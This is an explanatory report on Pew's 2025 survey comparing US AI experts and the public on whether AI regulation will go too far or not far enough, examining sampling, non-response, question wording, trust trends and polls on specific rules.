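# How AI experts and the US public compare on regulation in Pew's 2025 report

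## How Pew chose and surveyed the two groups

In 2024 Pew Research Center asked two groups in the United States, the general public and people Pew calls artificial intelligence (AI) experts, whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% of the public and 56% of the experts answered "not far enough".

Pew is a nonpartisan research organization that takes no policy positions. It surveyed the public from August 12 to 18, 2024, and the experts from August 14 to October 31, so everyone answered before that November's presidential election. Pew published the results on April 3, 2025, in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It asked the public some of the same questions again in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but that survey had no expert sample.

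The two percentages come from very different surveys, even though they look alike. Pew drew a random sample of the public, a population whose make-up it knows. It built its own list of experts and emailed everyone on it that it could reach, and about one in eight replied.

### The public survey

Pew selects people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. They cannot sign themselves up, as they can for opt-in polls. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) reports that errors in opt-in polls may be twice as large, on average, as those in polls that use random sampling.

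Pew surveyed the public through its American Trends Panel, a group of adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Since 2018, Pew has recruited members by drawing home addresses at random from a Postal Service file, mailing a letter to each, and asking the adult in the household with the next birthday to take part. For the AI survey, Pew and its contractor SSRS selected 5,961 panel members. Of these, 5,410 completed it, 215 by telephone and the rest online.

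That makes a response rate (the share of the people selected who complete the survey) of 91%. The rate is high because these people had already agreed to answer surveys. McClain and colleagues also give a cumulative response rate of 3%, which accounts for the people Pew lost at every stage. Only 11% of the people Pew first approached answered a recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to the panel, 73% joined, and 40% of those who joined were still active in August 2024. The cumulative rate is the product of all four rates, 0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.91, or about 0.03.

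Weighting can correct some of the imbalance in a sample. If it includes too few adults without a college degree, the pollster counts each of their answers for a little more, so that the group has its proper share. Pew weighted the public's answers by age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, party affiliation, voter registration, religion, internet use and volunteering, mostly using targets from government surveys. But weighting can only fix imbalances between groups. Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that it assumes people who reply think like people who don't, within each group. If college graduates who answer surveys differ from those who don't, weighting by education won't correct for that difference.

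Pew gives the public survey a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. A margin of error describes the luck of the draw. If Pew repeated the random draw many times, about 95 results in 100 would land within 1.6 points of the figure it would get by applying the same method to everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the textbook formula for a result near 50% is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

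which comes to 1.3 points for 5,410 people. Pew's figure is a little larger because unequal weights cost some precision.

The margin covers only sampling error, not errors from people who didn't reply, people missing from the address file, or people who misread the question. Pollsters can roughly check the total error in elections by comparing their estimates with the vote count, and Pew Research Center puts the average at closer to twice what the stated margin implies. Even if the public's margin of 1.6 points were doubled, its 58% would still be above half. This gives some reassurance, but only indirectly, because there is no national vote on whether AI regulation will go far enough.

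### The expert survey

The United States has no register of AI experts, so Pew made its own list. Its researchers worked with outside advisers to choose 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024. These included NeurIPS and AAAI, two large annual conferences where machine-learning and AI researchers publish papers, and FAccT and AIES, which focus on the fairness and ethics of AI. Others were business events, such as the AI Summit New York and the AI and Big Data Expo North America, and meetings on AI in finance, health care and government. Brian Kennedy, one of the survey's authors, explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that Pew wanted a range of perspectives and tried to reach women, Black and Hispanic experts in particular. For that reason, the list included affinity groups that meet at NeurIPS, such as Black in AI and Women in ML.

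Pew then collected the names of everyone who had presented at these conferences or published in their proceedings. Where a conference had no proceedings, Pew used its public list of speakers. Proceedings yield much longer lists than an expo's program, because they name every author of every paper rather than only the speakers. Pew gives no count by conference, but the big research meetings probably supplied most of the names.

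After removing people who lived abroad, Pew had 8,377 names. It found email addresses for 7,933 of them and invited everyone whose address it found. Pew did not draw names at random at this or any other stage.

Pew sent 200 invitations on August 14 and 400 more the next day, but received very few completed surveys. It paused until the academic year began and rewrote the invitation to make it more appealing and to stress the importance of the topic. On September 20, it ran an experiment on 400 people, offering a random half a $25 gift card. Based on the result, Pew decided to offer the card to everyone. It launched the full survey on October 3 and sent three reminders before the survey closed.

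Anyone who opened the survey first had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI. The 8,377 names ended up like this:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 1,013 |
| Refused or broke off | 41 |
| Never logged on | 6,850 |
| No email address found | 444 |
| Screened out as ineligible | 29 |

Excluding 29 ineligible people, 1,013 of 8,348 responded, a response rate of 12%. Pew could not weight their answers because no census of AI experts exists to provide a target for weighting. In the *Q&A*, Kennedy says the respondents do not represent the views of all AI experts.

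### Who the "AI experts" were

Of the experts surveyed, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Forty percent were current students. Men made up 74% of the group and women 21%. Half were Asian, 32% White, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black. Pew tried to reach Black and Hispanic experts but did not get enough of them to report their views separately. Four in ten respondents were under 30, and about two-thirds had worked on or studied AI for less than ten years.

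A typical respondent was a fairly young academic. The people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, mostly work outside academia, though readers may assume "AI experts" refers to them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a hand-picked database of notable models, attributes 87 of the 95 released in 2025 to industry, including 19 to OpenAI, and one to academia. The 21% of Pew's experts at private companies amount to a little over 200 people, and that category covers banks, hospital-software vendors and start-ups as well as frontier developers. Pew doesn't say how many respondents, if any, worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

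The sample is still useful. People who publish and present on AI know a good deal about it, and most of those in Pew's sample don't work for the firms that regulation would apply to. But a finding that these experts favor a policy doesn't establish that the people building frontier AI favor it.

### What a 12% response rate does to the result

A 12% response rate is typical for surveys of AI experts. In its *FAQ* on surveying AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts reports 15% for its own 2023 survey and 4% for a similar one by another team. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) had a rate of 6.2%, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) estimates 10%. But if the same kinds of people ignore every survey, all of these surveys miss the same views.

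To check whether the people who answered its 2023 survey differed from those who didn't, AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many of the non-respondents. It found that women had replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate. It also keeps its invitations vague, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk have less reason to opt in or out. Pew's methodology describes no such comparison, and its rewritten invitation instead emphasized the topic. That probably brought in more replies, but it may also have brought in more people who already cared about AI's place in society.

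Pew gives the expert survey a margin of error of 3.1 points, which is what the textbook formula yields for a random sample of 1,013 people. But Pew instead invited every expert it could find, and seven-eighths of them didn't reply. The U.S. Census Bureau (2021) notes that missing replies can cause errors even in a complete census, which has no sampling error. The main uncertainty in Pew's expert survey is what the people who didn't reply think.

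Dominitz and Manski show how to put numbers on it. Let *r* be the response rate, *a* the share of respondents who give some answer, and *b* the share of non-respondents who would have given it. Then

$$\text{share of the whole list} = r \cdot a + (1 - r) \cdot b$$

The survey measures the response rate and the share of respondents who answered "not far enough", but not the share of nonrespondents who would have given that answer. If that share could be anything from 0 to 100%, the share for the whole list could be anything from 7% to 95%. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

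These extremes are implausible. It is more useful to ask how different the non-respondents would have to be for the finding to no longer hold. Pew did not publish this calculation, so the one below is this report's own, based on Pew's figures. Among the experts who replied, 56% said "not far enough," 28% said "too far," and 16% were not sure.

"Not far enough" would be the majority answer across the whole list only if more than about 49% of non-respondents would have chosen it, which is 7 points below the 56% among respondents. This threshold comes from solving 0.12 × 56 + 0.88 × *b* = 50, where 0.12 is the fraction of the list that responded and *b* is the percentage of non-respondents who would have said "not far enough."

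Among respondents, "not far enough" leads "too far" by 28 points. For that lead to vanish across the whole list, non-respondents would have to favor "too far" by about 4 points (0.12 × 28 ÷ 0.88). That would be a 32-point swing from the respondents' answers, equivalent to about 16 in every 100 people switching from "not far enough" to "too far."

| If non-respondents had answered (not far enough / too far / not sure) | Whole list, not far enough | Whole list, too far |
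|---|---|---|
| 56 / 28 / 16, like the respondents | 56% | 28% |
| 49 / 28 / 23 | just under 50% | 28% |
| 40 / 44 / 16 | 42% | 42% |

The middle row shows that the majority could easily disappear without anyone switching sides, just because more people are unsure. A majority has to outnumber "too far" and "not sure" combined, and people who ignored a survey about AI may well have fewer settled opinions on regulating it.

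The same arithmetic applies to the public survey, where the cumulative response rate was even lower, at 3%. For the public's majority to disappear, the share holding that view would have to be about 8 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. That is nearly the same gap as for the experts, because the exact response rate hardly matters when it is this low. The public figure deserves more trust than the expert figure because Pew could weight it to known targets and because elections have tested that kind of polling.

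Non-response is much less likely to explain the experts' lead for "not far enough" over "too far" than their majority for "not far enough." Suppose the list held far more company employees than the sample did. University and company experts differed by 21 points on whether they trusted companies to develop AI responsibly. If they differed as much on regulation, and every lost "not far enough" became a "too far," the majority would disappear only if about 54% of non-respondents worked at companies, compared with 21% of respondents. That difference would be very large, though not impossible. Removing the lead would take a shift of about 76 points from universities to companies, which job sector alone can't produce because only 66% of respondents worked at universities. People would have had to decide whether to reply largely because of their views on regulation, which seems unlikely for a survey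 that also covered jobs, elections, medicine and chatbots.

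## What each group said about regulation and trust

### The regulation question

Pew asked both groups whether they worried more about too much AI regulation or too little, and also let them answer "not sure". It varied the order of the first two answers to avoid favoring either one.

| More concerned that the government will… | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
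| Go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure | 16% | 21% |

These figures come from the toplines that McClain and colleagues published with their report. Toplines are tables that give each question's exact wording and the share of people who chose each answer. The report's chapter on regulation, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), swaps two of the figures, putting "not sure" at 21% of experts and 16% of the public. The toplines have them the right way round, since the swapped figures would make the experts' answers add up to 105% and the public's to 95%.

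The two groups differ by 2 points on "not far enough" and by 7 points on "too far". Each survey has its own sampling error, so the margin for a difference between them has to allow for both:

$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + 3.1^2} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

Chance differences in who was sampled could easily produce a 2-point gap but would rarely produce a 7-point one. The 5-point gap on "not sure" is also too large to attribute to chance. This calculation assumes the experts were a random sample, which they were not, so the uncertainty in the comparison is at least 3.5 points.

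Experts and the public differ by more than the gap between 56% and 58%, because fewer experts were unsure and more of them worried about too much regulation. Among people who picked a side, 67% of experts and 73% of the public chose "not far enough".

Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, counting independents who lean toward either party, were more concerned about too little regulation than too much. McClain and colleagues give no similar breakdown for the experts. A comparison of experts at companies with those at universities would have been useful, since most AI regulation would apply to companies.

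### Similar answers despite very different views of AI

On most of Pew's other questions, the experts were far more positive about AI than the public was. In the table below, "highly concerned" combines the answers "extremely concerned" and "very concerned."

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
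| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
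| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

The agreement on regulation is surprising given the first six rows. One might expect people who are excited about a technology and think it will do good to worry more about rules that hold it back.

The last three rows suggest an explanation. People may answer the regulation question with particular harms in mind, rather than according to how they feel about AI overall. Both groups worry a great deal about inaccurate information and bias. When Pew asked roughly half of each group how AI would affect elections over the next 20 years, 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected a negative effect. An expert could think AI will be good for medicine, as most do, and still want the government to act on fake videos of candidates.

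This explanation is a conjecture. Testing it would require a cross-tabulation, a table showing how people who gave a certain answer to one question answered another. If the explanation is right, experts who are highly concerned about inaccurate information should choose "not far enough" more often than other experts. Pew has not published that table, and the totals alone are not enough to test the explanation. Since 70% and 56% add up to 126%, at least 26% of the experts must have given both answers, and as many as 56% could have. If the two views were unrelated, the share would be about 39%.

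The groups may also have reached the same answer for different reasons. More than half of the public worries about job loss, compared with a quarter of experts. If that worry accounts for much of the public's concern that regulation won't go far enough, the two groups want the government to deal with different problems.

Many experts are both optimistic about AI and worried about weak regulation. Since 76% expected to benefit personally and 56% answered "not far enough", at least about 32% must have done both. Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts at length in October and November 2024, and one who worked at a nonprofit described being "on both sides of this". The expert feared that with too much regulation "we're going to be left behind", but also said that "for us not to have guardrails" was "wild". Pew did not choose the 30 to represent experts in general, so this example does not show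 how many experts hold both views.

### Confidence in the government and in companies

Pew also asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI use effectively and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. It asked the two questions in random order.

| Confidence | Government: experts | Government: public | Companies: experts | Companies: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
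| A great deal | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 11% | 5% | 13% | 6% |
| Some | 30% | 22% | 27% | 24% |
| Not too much | 44% | 41% | 39% | 39% |
| None | 9% | 21% | 16% | 20% |
| Not sure | 3% | 9% | 1% | 8% |
| No answer | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Little or no confidence** | **53%** | **62%** | **55%** | **59%** |

The bottom row combines "not too much" and "none", leaving out the middle answer, "some". Among experts, 43% had at least some confidence in the government and 43% had at least some in companies, compared with 29% and 32% of the public. No more than 16% of experts or 8% of the public had "quite a bit" or "a great deal" of confidence in either institution.

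The share who distrusted the government was 9 points higher among the public than among the experts. That whole gap comes from people with no confidence at all, who made up 21% of the public and 9% of the experts. The gap on companies was 4 points, and rounding could explain why it exceeds the 3.5-point margin of error.

The experts were also more likely to have no confidence in companies (16%) than to have none in the government (9%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. One possible reason is that the experts doubted the government's competence more than its intentions. A university expert whom Pew interviewed had watched congressional hearings on AI and concluded that "they don't understand it at all". The expert doubted that the government could bring in enough people who understand AI, but still thought regulation was very important. This is one person's view, and the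 survey did not ask anyone to explain their lack of confidence.

#### How the answers varied by party and employer

In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The parties barely differed on companies, in which 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence. Republicans were also somewhat less worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

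Among the experts, the large divide was over companies:

| Little or no confidence in… | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |

McClain and colleagues describe the two groups' views of the government as similar. That is fair even though the figures are 8 points apart, because only a little over 200 of the experts worked at companies, and with so few people the margin of error for a difference between the groups is nearly 8 points. The 21-point gap in their views of companies is far outside that margin.

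The sample had about three university experts for every company expert, which raises the overall share of experts who lack confidence in companies. Pew doesn't publish a figure that counts the two groups equally, but averaging the results for university experts (60%) and company experts (39%) would lower that share from 55% to about 50%. If university experts made up much less than half of the sample, experts who lack confidence in companies would no longer be a majority. Equal weighting would barely change the figure for the government, which would fall from 53% to 52%.

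The experts' distrust of the government would remain whether academics or company employees were weighted more heavily, but their majority distrust of companies depends on the large share of academics in the sample. Nobody knows the right mix because there is no census of AI experts. Experts at companies may trust companies more because they know more about how carefully their employers work, because they are inclined to think well of the firms that pay them, or both. Pew's figures can't separate these explanations.

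### Public trust since 2024

Pew repeated both confidence questions in February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 US adults. The wording and the answer choices in the topline that Pew Research Center published match those of August 2024, so the results are comparable:

| Little or no confidence in… | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **The government to regulate AI effectively** | **62%** | **67%** |
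| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| **Companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | **59%** | **59%** |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Distrust of the government rose by 5 points, about twice what sampling error would explain. The share answering "none" rose from 21% to 26%, while the share answering "not too much" stayed at 41%.

Views within each party changed much more than the totals. Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by 9, which left Democrats as the more distrustful party. The main reason is probably that Donald Trump replaced Biden as president between the two surveys. Many people seem to answer the question based partly on who is running the government, not just on whether they think a government can regulate AI. On companies, the total didn't change because the two parties moved in opposite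 directions by about the same amount.

The experts' figure of 53% also dates from 2024. It may have changed just as much since then, but none of Pew's later surveys covered here included experts.

#### A 2025 result that doesn't belong in the trend

In March 2025, between those two surveys, Pew asked 3,605 adults a similar-sounding question. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. If this result were placed between the other two, distrust would appear to fall from 62% to 47% and then rise to 67%.

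The different result probably comes from a difference in the question. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire, Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), people rated their "trust" in "the United States" on a four-level scale, rather than their "confidence" in its government on a five-level scale. They also rated China and the European Union in the same set of questions. Only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, so the United States may have looked better by comparison. Any of these differences could have affected the result, but there is no way to tell by how much.

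The March survey is still useful for comparing the parties, since everyone in it answered the same question. Among Democrats, 56% distrusted the United States as a regulator, compared with 38% of Republicans. Two months after Trump took office, Democrats had apparently already replaced Republicans as the more distrustful party. Democrats were also more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than the United States (36%).

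Pew's most recent result on trust comes from *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026), which reported on December 4, 2026, that few Americans are confident that the leaders of tech companies will act in the public's interest. That result concerns leaders and their motives, so it does not update the earlier figure of 59% who lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

#### Concern about AI

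Pew has used the same wording since December 2022 to ask how people feel about AI in daily life. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to the topline from Pew Research Center (2026). The share who were more excited has stayed around 10% since 2023.

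Republicans and Democrats differ in their confidence in the government, but they are now about equally concerned about AI. Anderson and Bishop found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it in June 2025. In 2023, this view was much more common among Republicans.

The overall share has held steady, but the shares within age groups have changed. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47%. More people of nearly all ages now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The total rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, further above the 39% of experts who expected fewer jobs in 2024.

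None of these later publications includes a new result for the regulation question. Pew may have asked it again without releasing the answers. In the February 2026 topline, a note that Pew is holding back some questions appears just before the confidence questions, where the regulation question was in 2024. For now, the 58% and 56% figures describe opinion in the second half of 2024, when a third of US adults had ever used a chatbot. By February 2026, about half were using them.

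## What the regulation question can show about support for binding rules

Most AI experts and most US adults worried more about too little regulation than too much. Pew didn't ask whether they wanted binding rules, meaning legal duties with penalties, for the companies that build frontier AI, so the result can't show that most of them did.

### The wording

Pew told people to think about the use of AI in the United States, then asked "are you more concerned that the U.S. government will" either "go too far regulating its use" or "not go far enough regulating its use". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* gives this wording for both surveys. Pew made the results more reliable by rotating the answers and offering "not sure", but people could still understand the question in different ways.

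Which outcome someone is "more concerned" about depends on how likely and how bad they think each one is. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance of too much regulation and a 20% chance of too little, but thinks too little would be five times as bad. Multiplying likelihood by harm gives 0.2 × 5 = 1 for too little and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for too much, so they would answer "not far enough" even though they think too much regulation is twice as likely. Someone who is barely worried about either outcome could give the same answer.

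The word "will" makes the question partly a forecast, so the answer depends on the gap between the regulation a person wants and the regulation they expect. Someone who wants strict rules and expects them has little reason to answer "not far enough", while someone who wants only light rules may give that answer if they expect none.

The phrase "its use" covers everything from hiring software to fake videos. It doesn't single out the development of frontier AI, although Pew's question about confidence in companies mentioned both developing and using AI. Early in the public survey, Pew described AI as technology that learns human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Many people may not have had frontier AI in mind. In August 2024, 28% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

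Pew didn't define "far enough" in its question. It didn't specify a type of rule, mention any drawbacks of regulation or give a baseline, and it didn't offer "about right" as an answer.

### A forecast made before the 2024 election

People answered the question before the 2024 presidential election, without knowing who would be president the following year. Joe Biden had signed an executive order in 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Someone who liked Biden's approach might have answered "not sure" in August 2024 and "not far enough" six months later, without changing their mind about what the rules should be.

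The change of administration could have moved answers in either direction. Democrats' confidence in the government as a regulator has fallen sharply since 2024, so more of them may now expect too little regulation. Republicans' confidence has risen, so some who feared overreach under Biden may no longer fear it. People could also make different forecasts from Trump's position. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow AI development but also said "we can put guardrails", as Hendrix reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

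Commentators sometimes report the result as a judgment of what the government has already done, when respondents were expressing a worry about what it will do. For example, Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, an article for the polling site RealClearPolling, wrote that 58% had said the government had "not gone far enough".

The Annenberg Public Policy Center did ask Americans in 2026 whether the government had done enough about AI, and it offered a middle option. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. So a majority can still choose "too little" when a middle option is available. But Annenberg asked a different question under a different president, so we can't tell from its result how many people would have chosen "about right" in Pew's survey.

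### How the answer and support for rules can come apart

Three invented respondents show the problem:

- A nurse thinks existing privacy law would be enough if the government enforced it. She doubts that it will, so she answers "not far enough", even though she wants no new rules.
- An engineer wants the government to license frontier models. He also fears that Congress will bury small companies in paperwork, so he answers "go too far".
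- A lawyer likes the rules of 2024 as they are and fears that the next president will repeal them. She answers "not far enough" but doesn't want the government to add anything.

Survey data from Europe show a similar pattern. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the answers to different questions depend on each other. It estimates how many people support legal requirements for AI, depending on what they think of European Union regulation:

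| View of EU regulation | Support legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 93% |
| Appropriate | 92% |
| Don't know | 88% |
| Too strict | 73% |

Almost everyone who wanted stricter regulation supported legal requirements, but so did nearly three-quarters of those who thought regulation was already too strict. If Americans are at all similar, the share who would accept some binding rule may be higher than 58%. Support for any particular rule could still be much lower.

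### From worry to binding rules

Several steps separate Pew's result from the conclusion that a majority favors binding rules on frontier AI:

| Step | Do Pew's data support it? |
|---|---|
| People worry more about too little regulation than too much | Yes, for 58% of the public and 56% of the experts who replied |
| They want more regulation than they expect | Probably for most, though some may simply think too little would be the worse mistake |
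| They want more regulation than already exists | Not directly, because Pew named no starting point |
| They want legal duties with penalties, not just guidance or better enforcement | Only partly, because "regulating" usually implies rules but need not mean new ones |
| They want those duties to cover the development of frontier AI | No |
| They would still want them after hearing the costs | No |

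There is still a good case for reading the result as support for rules. In everyday English, regulating something means making and enforcing rules for it. People who opposed all AI rules had an obvious answer in "go too far", yet only 21% of the public and 28% of the experts chose it. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats chose "not far enough". Pollsters who ask directly what people want get a similar result. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of the Republicans it polled also wanted more regulation.

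People can agree on wanting more regulation without agreeing on any rule, which is the case against reading their answers as support for binding rules. The 58% who answered "not far enough" include people who worry about jobs, privacy, fake videos, biased decisions and dangerous future systems. If they split evenly among four of these worries, and each person backed only a rule addressing their own, no rule would have the support of more than about 15% of the public. People probably also back rules that address other people's worries, but Pew's question doesn't measure how often.

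Pew's result makes it hard to argue that most Americans wanted the federal government to leave AI alone. But it is weak evidence that they wanted the government to license frontier models or require safety tests.

### Does low trust undercut support?

Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. This may be why they expected too little regulation, since people who think Congress is slow, confused or too close to the industry will expect it to do too little. The Next Web (2026) interprets Pew's later figure of 67% in roughly this way, suggesting that the public has noticed the lack of a coherent federal framework. People who distrust the government for these reasons could still strongly support rules.

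Others may distrust the government because they think it would write bad rules or enforce them badly. They might prefer that it not try.

The totals in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) limit how many people could have held both views. As with the experts' worries about inaccurate information, the smallest possible overlap is whatever the two shares add up to beyond 100%. Pew hasn't published this calculation, but anyone can make it from the totals:

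| Said "not far enough" and had little or no confidence in the government | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible share | 20% | 9% |
| Share if the two views were unrelated | 36% | 30% |
| Largest possible share | 58% | 53% |

Anywhere from a third to all of the members of the public who worried about too little regulation could have distrusted the government. The full distribution of answers narrows this range a little. Only 29% of the public had "some" or more confidence in the government, so at least half of those who answered "not far enough" had little or no confidence or gave no opinion.

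A cross-tabulation of the two questions would replace each range with a single figure. It would also show whether people who distrust the government choose "not far enough" more often than other people. They should choose it more often if they mainly expect the government to do nothing, and "go too far" more often if they mainly expect bad rules. The table would have to separate the parties, because Republicans in 2024 distrusted the government more and worried less about weak regulation, so a difference between the parties could look like an effect of distrust. Even split by party, the table would not show which rules people wanted.

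Pew has released the data needed to make this table for the public's answers. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Datasets* includes the August 2024 survey of the public but not the expert survey, which is also missing from the technology datasets on the page for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 168*. Unless Pew releases the expert data elsewhere, outside researchers can't make the same table for the experts.

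*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) gives more direct evidence on trust, from a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced AI, and people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that distrust of the government takes away some support for rules, while distrust of companies adds some. Many people distrust both. In Pew's 2024 survey, at least 21% of the public must have had little or no confidence in either.

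People who distrust the government don't necessarily want companies to write the rules instead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment run in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. Participants chose between two proposed regulations that could differ in three features:

- **Purpose:** protecting people from harm or encouraging innovation
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms
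- **Level:** national or international

This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Participants preferred safety to innovation and public rules to self-regulation. But every choice was between two regulations, so a preference for one doesn't show that people would rather have it than no regulation.

Some people would prefer that neither the government nor the industry regulate AI. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts to do so. Such experts could write standards or test models, but they would need legal authority from the government to impose penalties.

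### How wording and stated costs change the answers

Pew worded the regulation question the same way for everyone, so its data can't show how much the wording affected people's answers. Experiments on related questions suggest it could matter quite a bit.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether information about AI's environmental effects changes what people want from the government. They preregistered their experiment, fixing the plan in advance, and ran it online with a representative US sample of 2,142 people. Some participants read positive messages about these effects and others read negative ones. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled technology.

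Before asking about regulation, Pew asked both groups how concerned they were about seven possible problems with AI, including job loss and impersonation. Those questions may have brought harms to mind and pushed some people toward "not far enough". Pew also asked about possible benefits, such as higher productivity, which might have had the opposite effect. The regulation question always came after these items, so there is no way to measure either effect.

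Small changes in wording may also have affected polls about a pause in AI development. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on some AI development. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* compares two US polls on the proposal. The polling company YouGov found 58% to 61% in favor, depending on the framing, and 19% to 23% against. The research group Rethink Priorities, which told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter instead of more than 1,000, found 51% in favor and 25% against.

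Support dropped by 7 to 10 points, and a shift of just over 8 points would remove the public's majority on Pew's regulation question. But the two organizations surveyed different people, which may account for some of the difference. More recent polls are also hard to compare. Hendrix found five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

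Voters can still support regulation when a poll question mentions its drawbacks. In March 2025, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that 62% of voters favored strict rules to make AI safe and fair "even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation, even at greater risk. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority still preferred stricter rules when the drawback was more specific: the United States might lose its lead in AI to China.

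Neither poll shows how much the stated drawback reduced support, because neither had a comparable group answer the same question without it. The 2025 wording also included a promise that strict rules would make AI safe and fair, which may have offset some of the reduction. A better test would show a proposed rule alone to a random half of respondents and the same rule with its likely drawback to the other half.

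## What surveys that name specific rules have found

### Laws that people could accept or reject

Pew asked people whether they worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or too little. Other pollsters have described a specific law and asked people whether they want it. The most detailed example is *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. It surveyed 1,202 US adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. The respondents came from opt-in online panels rather than a random sample, but before deciding on each proposal they read a briefing and usually arguments for and against it. According to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side of the debate reviewed this material.

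The main proposal was a test for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance coverage for a treatment. The government, or a third party it had verified, would check each program for legal violations, bias and weak security. The proposal is a binding rule because a program could not go into general use without passing.

Overall, 79% favored the test and 20% opposed it. Support was 81% among Democrats, 63% among independents and 84% among Republicans, even though the White House had just published a plan that recommended against regulating AI.

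Before answering, people rated five arguments for the test and five against. Each supporting argument convinced between 77% and 84% of them, and each opposing argument convinced between 59% and 69%. The most convincing opposing argument, at 69%, was that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could build their own political bias into the tests. Since 79% favored the test, at least 48% must have favored it even though they found that argument convincing.

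Some of that support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal 6 or higher and 15% rated it exactly 5.

The program asked for a verdict only after showing the arguments, so its 2025 survey can't show how many minds they changed. A rough comparison is possible with the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 2,509 adults from February 11 to 26, 2026. It put similar proposals to about 2,000 people each, without arguments:

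| Proposal | In favor, 2025 (after a briefing) | In favor, 2026 (no arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| Test new decision-making AI before use | 79% | 78% |
| Let the government audit decision-making AI already in use | 78% | 74% |
| Make companies tell the government how they trained their AI | 74% | – |
| Require labels on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) | 80% | 86% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign ads | 80% | 82% |
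| Seek a treaty banning weapons that fire without human command | 74% | 79% |
| Create a federal AI agency that can enforce regulations | – | 80% |
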